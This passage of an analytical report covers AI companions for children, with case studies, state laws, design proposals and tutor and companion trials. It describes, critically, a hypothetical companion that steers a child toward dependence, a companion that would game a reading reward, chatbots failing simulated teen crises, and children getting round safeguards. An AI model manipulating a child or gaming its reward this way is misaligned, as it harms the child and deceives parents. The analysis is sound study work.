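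| Abuse at home | Does what she asks, even if she asks for silence | May alert the person who hits her | Follows whatever protocol the law requires | Gets her to a safe adult and doesn't alert the parent she has accused |
| A hidden belief | Refuses | Instils it | Depends on whether the law forbids it | Refuses |

**Mia's violin.** The case for a delegate looks strongest here, because the decision belongs to her parents and they have made it. But a right to be heard is of little use to a ten-year-old who can't argue her case, so a trustee would help her with the letter, and a sensible father might be glad that it did. It wouldn't invent reasons for her. If its notes showed that she asks to quit mainly after bad lessons, it would tell her so before she sent the letter. It could also follow her father's request openly, by saying "Your dad asked me to remind you about practice", so that if she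 was annoyed, she would know the request came from him.

**The fourteen-year-old's questions.** The agent and the trustee act almost identically here, and both are right not to tell the girl's parents. The Convention gives children freedom of thought and religion, with guidance from their parents, and protects their privacy. A fourteen-year-old who wonders whether God exists is not in any danger her parents need to know about. They might sincerely want to help, but she can go to them when she is ready, and she may never do so if the companion tells them first. A trustee would tell her at the start which things it can't keep private. It would also avoid drawing conclusions for her, since thinking about a girl in her class may mean a great deal or very little.

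The law protects this privacy only in part. California's law doesn't require a company to tell parents about such questions, but parents can still ask for a child's personal information under the state's general privacy law. In New York, the companion would have to act the next evening as though she had never asked. That guards against a company building a profile of her doubts, though she may find it strange to start again each time. OpenAI's new Spec comes closer to what a trusted adult would do. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, ChatGPT may remember what a user has told it in private but shouldn't repeat it in a message meant for other people. Clubic's examples involve friends and colleagues rather than parents, who are a harder case.

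A child's report of abuse shows why a companion should not always act as the parents' delegate. Parents have no authority to hit a child and conceal it, so they cannot delegate that authority to a companion. Any feature that reports automatically to a linked account is dangerous, because that account may belong to the abuser. A companion that acts as the child's agent and simply follows her wishes also does badly, since a frightened child often asks for secrecy and may need help anyway. A trustee would believe her enough to act, tell her that it isn't her fault, and help her reach a teacher, a relative she trusts or a helpline.

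Whether the assistant should contact the authorities itself is a harder question. American teachers generally have to report suspected abuse, but neither of the two laws puts that duty on a chatbot. Children also make up stories and act out scenes with their companions, so a system used by millions would send many mistaken reports. A trained person at the company could review the serious cases first, but then a stranger would read what the child said.

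California's law partly protects children who are in danger from a parent. It expressly allows companions to give children information about abuse and neglect. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it may alert a linked parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it can connect her to a crisis line instead. But once the company knows that a child has seriously harmed herself, a separate provision requires it to notify a parent "if practicable", without repeating the exception for children who would be in danger. A court might read the exception into that provision, but a girl who hurts herself because of what her father does shouldn't have to depend on a court doing so.

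New York's law creates the opposite problem. Its ban on unprompted questions about feelings could stop a companion from asking a child whether everything is all right at home. The 12-hour rule could also stop it from connecting what she said on Monday with what she said on Thursday, and the experts Yu and colleagues interviewed look for such patterns. Legislators wrote both rules to prevent false intimacy, but the rules could also leave a real problem unnoticed. An exception for a child's safety would fix this with little downside.

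Suppose a father wants his daughter to share his religion and asks the companion to work it into her bedtime stories without telling her he asked. He may try to pass on his faith, including through stories. But when he tells the stories himself, she knows what he believes, can ask him awkward questions and can notice when he has no answer. She would lose all of that if the companion told them for him, and the companion would also seem to her to be an independent source that agreed with her father.

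The two laws do little about this. California's list of forbidden conduct doesn't mention beliefs. New York's would stop the companion from presenting the religion as its own opinion, but a story with a moral might be allowed unless the attorney general adds a rule against it. OpenAI's Spec is clearer, at least in principle. Under it, Clubic reports, ChatGPT shouldn't use what it knows about a user to slant its answers without her knowledge. A company that treats the companion as an ordinary product could still sell the feature to parents, and some would buy it.

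A trustee would refuse and tell the father why. He could still tell his daughter the stories himself, and the trustee could offer to answer her questions about the family's religion truthfully or to suggest that she ask him. If she later asked whether anyone had tried to influence what it tells her, it would have to say yes.

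## Designs meant to serve the child's later interests, and what trials show

A company that wanted its companion to act as Mia's trustee would have to turn that duty into a design its engineers can build and outsiders can check. Researchers have proposed several such designs, but most have not been built. The best trials so far tested AI tutors, whose task is simpler.

### Rewarding the companion for what a child can do

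The companion could stop guessing what Mia will want and earn its reward by widening what she can bring about. Empowerment, as Kanwal and Tran describe it, measures how strongly a person's actions influence which future states she can reach. Engineers often write it like this:

empowerment = the largest possible value of *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

Here *A* is what she does, *S* is the outcome, and *H* is uncertainty in bits. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before learning what she did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference is called mutual information, and engineers calculate it for the mix of actions that makes it largest.

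If each action reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. Eight reachable outcomes give 3 bits, two give 1 bit, and one gives 0 bits. Empowerment is lower when actions are less reliable. If Mia can choose between two plans for Saturday but ends up with the one she didn't choose one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits. If her parents ignore her choice and toss a coin, she has 0 bits.

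Version A, the companion that steers Mia towards itself, would earn less of this reward if it left her too tired for swimming and with no friends to visit, however content she was. The developers also wouldn't need to decide whether playing the violin is good for her. But empowerment has the same problem as the open future, because somebody has to decide which options count. A choice among eight hats for a cartoon avatar is worth 3 bits, while the choice between keeping and quitting the violin is worth 1, so a companion could raise its reward by adding hats. Engineers could treat all the hats as one outcome, but then they would be deciding what matters. Empowerment also counts dangerous options, so Mia would gain it by learning to open the medicine cabinet.

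If a companion measures how many options a child has, a commitment counts as a loss. Suppose Mia could do any of eight things on Friday evening, and a friend asks her to play a duet at the school concert. If she says yes and keeps her promises, she has one option left, a loss of 3 bits. A companion that counted only Friday's options would advise her to say no. Counting later options might reverse that advice, because playing in concerts may lead to other things at fifteen, but the companion would then have to forecast five years of her life.

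Kanwal and Tran give empowerment a smaller role. They argue that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour keeping her options open. They add that counting external outcomes isn't enough, since a system can also narrow what a person believes and cares about. They don't give a formula for this version. Empowerment still seems useful as a warning sign. If Mia can no longer fall asleep without the companion, she can do less than she could last year, and her mother can notice that without calculating empowerment.

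### Limits on how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran include empowerment among five limits in an approach they call constructive alignment. They start from the view that people form their preferences partly by acting, so an AI system that someone uses every day can't avoid helping to form that person's preferences. The system tries to improve its estimate of how well the person's life goes, but it may use only policies within the five limits.

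They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Mia may want another episode tonight, hope to pass a swimming test, think of herself as a swimmer and care about keeping promises.

| Limit | What the companion must do | How it could fail Mia |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid causing too much conflict between the layers | It could end the conflict by getting her to stop caring about swimming |
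| Reflective endorsement | Keep her later dissatisfaction low | It will have influenced her later judgement |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences close to a baseline | The result depends on who chooses the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate | It settles little when the question is one of taste |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep options open when it is unsure what she wants | It may protect trivial options |

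Bounded influence is the easiest design to test numerically. At each step, developers estimate the gap between Mia's expected preferences with the companion and those under a baseline, such as a human tutor. Each gap must stay below a cap, and their sum must stay within a budget.

Suppose developers check every week how often Mia would choose a book over a cartoon. With a good tutor she would choose the book on 30% of evenings, and with version B, the companion that steers her towards reading, on 40%. This gap uses 0.1 of the budget each week, so a budget of 2 runs out after 20 weeks. A four-week craze with a gap of 0.5 would also use up 2. If Mia's new taste for reading lasted a year, it would use 5.2, more than twice as much as the craze. That seems backwards, because most parents would hope for a lasting taste for reading from version B.

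A cap of 0.2 would at least rule out the craze. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the gap from the baseline at any moment, so the companion could move Mia almost the full 0.2 on the first evening. Limiting how much the gap can grow each week would fit their purpose better. The formula also compares averages, so a policy that was equally likely to make Mia obsessed with books or put her off them might show no gap.

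The limits work better together than separately. A child's later endorsement is weak evidence if the companion could have shaped it freely, but a companion with a small influence budget is less able to do so.

Epistemic integrity may be the most useful of the five for a child. If Mia spends her evenings with the companion partly because she thinks it misses her, the companion mustn't encourage that belief. Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting those theories changes those wants. Mia might want to quit the violin because she thinks real violinists find it easy from the start. Telling her otherwise would influence her, but it is hard to see why anyone would object.

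Kanwal and Tran propose a framework but report no experiment. They leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how large the budget should be, and acknowledge that each choice involves a value judgement. A company that made those choices alone could set a budget large enough for version A to pass.

### Help that fades as skill grows

Teachers have a much older way to prevent dependence. They help a pupil with what she can almost do and withdraw the help as she improves. Educational researchers call this scaffolding, and they call the gradual withdrawal fading. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, review 100 studies of young people and AI and describe several tools that work this way. Some give hints before solutions, some leave gaps in computer code for the child to fill, and some stop helping once a pupil shows that she understands.

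Version B could gradually reduce its help with reading. In September it might read one page aloud and have Mia read the next. By November it would help only with words she got stuck on, and by spring it would just ask what had happened in the chapter. It should decide when to reduce its help based on something she does without it, such as reading to her teacher, because her progress in the app partly reflects that help.

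Withholding answers is different from fading, which means gradually reducing help, and it can backfire. In one of the studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed, step-by-step help with writing made weaker pupils rely on the AI more, because the long feedback took effort to work through and they had little lesson time. Tightly structured guidance can also hinder creative exploration. Saha and colleagues found no study that had tested whether fading made pupils less reliant on AI over time.

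Fading also loses the company revenue if families pay by the month, because they can cancel once the child no longer needs the companion. A school could pay for results instead, but that is easier to arrange for reading than for companionship in the evenings.

It is less clear what should fade in a companion. If Mia practises asking to join a game at break, the rehearsals can get shorter as she gets braver. But comfort after a bad day isn't a skill she will finish learning, and people don't normally outgrow their friends on a schedule. The companion could still encourage her to tell other people first, for example by asking whether her grandmother knows about a quarrel.

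### Aims that a child can see and change

If the companion tells Mia that it is designed to get her to read more, that is honest, but she also needs a way to act on the information. Developers could list the companion's aims on a page that she and her parents can both read, with a reason for each and a button to pause it. Pausing an aim must also stop the company from rewarding the companion for pursuing it. If Mia turns off the mystery game but the company still rewards the companion in training for the number of pages she reads, it may well find another way to get her to chapter three.

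Saha and colleagues describe children who preferred AI tools that made suggestions but let them make the important choices. They also describe communication aids that let children reject a suggested word, skip a turn or show that they were unsure. Parents sometimes guided the children's hands to a choice anyway. Similarly, Mia's father might have made the choice behind a setting that Mia supposedly chose.

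She might also ask for more cliffhangers and mean it, but version A would have helped create that wish. It would make sense to let her reduce the companion's influence immediately and on her own, but to require a few days' wait and a parent's agreement to increase it. That seems like about the right amount of control for a ten-year-old.

The page of aims must also be short, because long explanations can overwhelm children. The company may find it hard to measure whether the page has worked. Saha and colleagues report that one scale of children's trust in AI didn't reliably measure everything it was meant to.

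Developers could also give Mia control over the companion's notes. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* proposes research on whether users can inspect, correct, delete and export the memories a companion keeps. It says that owning these memories might strengthen users' autonomy, but might also deepen their attachment or make losing the companion feel more personal. If Mia spends a year correcting and adding to the notes, she may find them harder to delete than notes she has never seen.

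### Less memory and shorter sessions

Limits on memory and time are easier to build and check than anything above, and American states now require some of them. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that product teams at AI companies repeatedly asked whether to limit time or the number of turns, and how often to remind users that the system isn't a person. The experts she consulted saw these choices as connected. Together, the choices can keep a chatbot close to a tool or let it gradually replace a relationship.

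A time limit would give Mia back some of her evening. Shorter conversations may also be safer, since Saha and colleagues report that some systems forget earlier instructions as a conversation gets longer. A companion with little memory has fewer notes it can use to learn what keeps her talking.

A crude time limit could make things worse. If the companion shuts down after an hour in the middle of a story, Mia is left with an unintended cliffhanger. Designers can build in natural stopping points so that the story ends at about the time she should stop. Saha and colleagues also warn that abrupt restrictions may send young people to another system, and that those who use companions because they are lonely will still be lonely. Some children will get round the limit. Several studies describe children rephrasing their requests to avoid safeguards, but none of the 100 studies retested a safeguard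 after its users had had time to adapt.

Forgetting can also make a companion's advice worse. Special-education teachers who withheld pupils' photographs and detailed records from an AI system sometimes got less suitable advice from it. A companion with no notes couldn't point out that Mia asks to quit the violin mainly after bad lessons. Letting families exclude only particular topics from its memory would avoid some of this loss. They might allow notes on books and swimming but not on quarrels, although Mia may most want it to remember the quarrels.

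### Audits that last for months

Any of these designs might work in a demonstration and fail months later, so someone outside the company should keep checking. Auditors could run accounts that behave like children of different ages and use the companion most evenings for several months, then compare how it treats those accounts at the start and at the end. They could also follow real children's sleep, reading and friendships, with their families' consent. They would need to repeat some of this work after each major update.

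Even short outside tests have found serious failures. In research cited by Saha and colleagues, companion chatbots responded inappropriately to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and referred the user to suitable help in only 10%. In another study, the best automated safety filter missed about a third of risky conversations between young people and AI.

Auditors can reach the wrong conclusions if they test a companion on people unlike the children who will use it. Developers trained one system for detecting sexual risk on conversations with adults posing as minors, and it did poorly on young people's real messages. Young people can spot harms that researchers miss, but some who tried found the work burdensome and the material disgusting. An auditor who discovers in month four that a companion has made some children miserable also needs the power to have it changed or withdrawn.

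Saha and colleagues describe a proposal for platforms to pay for safety work that independent bodies control. This would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, but the company would still control the product, so auditors would depend on it for the training data and records that explain why a companion behaves as it does.

### What happened when pupils had AI tutors

The experiment that bears most directly on dependence took place in Turkish high schools. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics. Nearly 1,000 pupils took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine. One group used a chat interface much like ChatGPT, another used a version with input from teachers that gave hints instead of answers, and the third had only traditional resources such as a textbook.

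*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the study, reports that during practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version did 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had it. The safeguards in the hint-giving version largely prevented this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch.

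A company that looked only at practice scores would have considered both products successful. The ordinary chatbot's harm became visible only when pupils had to work alone, which is a good reason to judge version B by what Mia reads when it is switched off. The hint-giving version improved practice scores by 127%, far more than the ordinary chatbot did, but its main achievement was avoiding harm, since it gave pupils no comparable advantage afterwards.

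Two larger trials from 2026 tested tutors that already discouraged pupils from just taking answers.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 1,763, aged 13 or over, in 48 classes | Pupils in remedial mathematics at 18 middle schools |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years |
| How they used the AI | In pairs, in lessons that a teacher planned and led | Individually, by opening a chat while practising |
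| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary remedial teaching, some of it with other software |
| Effect on mathematics scores | 0.26 standard deviations | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the Sierra Leone trial, which tested a feature of Google's chatbot meant to guide pupils rather than solve problems for them. Researchers randomly chose half the classes in each school and year group to use it for two lessons a week. The chatbot asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2%. The estimated gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

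Stronger pupils gained more. The trial's estimated gain was about 0.06 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation below average, and 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above. Google acknowledges that this could widen gaps between pupils, and stresses that the teachers were essential to the result. The teachers set the goals, paired the pupils and led a discussion at the end.

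*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied the use in Tennessee of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that works alongside the exercises on the learning site Khan Academy and mostly waited for pupils to ask for help. Nearly all pupils tried it, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Pupils' gains were about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so Oreopoulos and Low think the gains probably came from the practice.

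Younger children may need even more encouragement. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI literacy platform in elementary schools. Nearly half the children who were meant to use it independently never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Having an adult there to keep them engaged raised this by one to four minutes.

These results suggest that a tutor may teach a child hardly anything if it waits for her to start using it, and Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start up by itself during practice. Designers could probably get more children to use a tutor by adding messages, stories and a friendly character, but version A uses the same methods to keep Mia from her violin. In Sierra Leone, a teacher and a timetable got 69% of pupils to at least 12 hours of use without emotional appeals from a chatbot.

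*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found something similar in AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students. It reports that AI can help students manage their own learning if it is not allowed to supply answers, focuses on strategy and reflection, and follows clear safety rules. It also calls for longer follow-up.

All these trials measured learning or the habits behind it, and none measured companionship. Teachers in Sierra Leone said that pupils rushed to class and pressed for more time with the chatbot. The pupils may have come to enjoy mathematics, or just the chatbot. The difference hardly matters for a tutor as long as the pupils learn, but it would be the main thing to test in a companion.

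### Thirty days with simulated children

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied companionship with simulated users to avoid putting children at risk. A language model played a child or young adult with a given background, way of speaking and set of feelings. After each simulated day, another model adjusted those feelings in response to the conversation, by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The character returned to the companion the next day with the adjusted feelings.

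Six AI models each played the companion to 72 characters. Each of the 432 trials covered 30 simulated days, with up to seven exchanges a day. Another model scored each day's replies from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). When it found a serious failure, it looked for earlier replies that had led to it and took a point off those days too.

| Age of simulated user | Product the AI played | Average safety score | Trials at or above their first-day score, averaged over 30 days |
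|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | Companion for young children | 2.91 | 55.3% |
| 7–13 | Study helper | 3.17 | 54.5% |
| 14–18 | Emotional-support companion | 3.17 | 51.3% |
| 19–29 | Very humanlike companion | 2.64 | 56.1% |

The last column compares each trial's running average with its score on the first day. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety, most of all for adolescents, and that a reliable estimate takes about 20 simulated days. Comparing with the first day makes the decline look more certain than it is, because roughly half the trials would end up below their first-day score even if a companion's scores only varied from day to day around a steady average. The figures do support the weaker claim that one day's conversation is a poor guide to the following month.

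The age groups aren't directly comparable either, because each had its own product and list of risks, and three different language models played the users. The 7–13 group talked to a study helper, so its fairly good average is weak evidence about a companion that Mia confides in. In that group, the companions scored only about 2.47 for helping without taking over the child's work. On making clear that they weren't people, only 4 of 18 trials still averaged at least their first-day score after 30 days, which is a bad result but comes from very few trials.

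When simulated adolescents tested the limits of intimacy, all six companion models scored lower with moderately vulnerable characters than with either the most or the least vulnerable. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious distress triggers safeguards that subtler signs don't. If real companions behave the same way, teenagers who only hint at a problem may get less protection than those who state it.

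Three experts rescored 100 of the conversations, and the automatic scores agreed with theirs fairly well. This supports the scoring of the companion's replies, but the simulated children are still unrealistic. A simulated ten-year-old can't lose sleep, has no mother to notice that she is tired, and becomes attached only as quickly as the designers allow. Developers can use such a simulation to find bad replies before a child sees them, but not to learn how a year of good replies would affect her.

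### Companions and real people

Some of the evidence from real users is encouraging. *What Parents Can See* (2026) cites research in which people aged 16 to 21 got emotional and practical support from a mental-health chatbot and liked that it was anonymous, always available and didn't judge them. It adds that research on benefits hasn't focused on adolescents or AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which a companion left people less lonely and more connected to their university than a group that got nothing. The participants were well past Mia's age, and a weekly club might have helped them as much.

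Longer use looks less promising. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, and followed up about a year later, when only 439 (37%) responded. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing responses, but they didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so some other change, such as a friend moving away, may have caused both more chatting and lower well-being.

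Saha and colleagues describe teenagers who slept badly, missed schoolwork, and had tried and failed to stop using companions. One had deleted the app and still thought about its characters every day, writing, "I feel like I abandoned them". Removing a companion therefore doesn't necessarily end a child's attachment to it. Teenagers who write about such trouble aren't typical users, so their accounts can't show how common it is.

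A companion might plausibly slow a child's social development even if she never becomes dependent on it. Neugnot-Cerioli explains that young people learn partly from reactions they didn't expect. If Mia makes a joke and her friend looks hurt, she has to rethink what she assumed about the joke or the friend, but a companion that laughs at everything gives her no reason to do so. Saha and colleagues report related effects in classrooms, where some pupils began asking AI their questions instead of classmates, and quieter pupils asked their teachers even less.

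The same sensitivity to feedback could make a well-designed companion useful. Neugnot-Cerioli notes that AI can help teenagers practise difficult conversations or put a worry into words, especially if they have no adult they trust. The experts she consulted had more confidence in systems with a clear purpose than in open-ended companions. This is expert opinion about adolescents, not a trial result, but it favours a companion that helps Mia prepare to talk to her friend over one that offers to replace the friend.

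Researchers have barely tested the features meant to prevent attachment. The features Saha and colleagues list include a limited life story for the companion, natural stopping points, and encouragement to reconnect with people offline. No study tested any of these for long enough to tell whether it reduced attachment or dependence. Across all the risks they examined, Saha and colleagues counted 80 pairings of a risk with a countermeasure. In half of these pairings the countermeasure was only a proposal, and researchers had evaluated it in only 14.

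The review covers a set of computing conferences and journals, so it may have missed trials in psychology or medicine. It also points to a reason for the gap. None of the 100 studies tried to change how the AI model itself was aligned, and Saha and colleagues observe that "the community that shapes the model does not study children". Most of the people who could give Mia's companion a different reward function could not tell whether it had done her any good.

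A useful trial would take the AI away after a period of use, which was the most revealing part of the Turkish experiment. Researchers could randomly assign families to a companion that has stopping points and gradually reduces its help, an ordinary companion, or no companion. After a school year, they would withdraw the companions for a month and record whom the children turned to, how they slept and whether they still read. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* proposes one part of this, comparing the same companion with and without software built to manage the relationship carefully.

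Such a trial would be hard to run well. Some children would be upset to lose their companion, so the researchers would have to plan for that and let families leave early. The product might also change during the trial, as Google's chatbot did in the last three weeks of the one in Sierra Leone. A child who joined at ten would be eleven when the trial ended, which is too young to show whether the companion had served their long-term interests.
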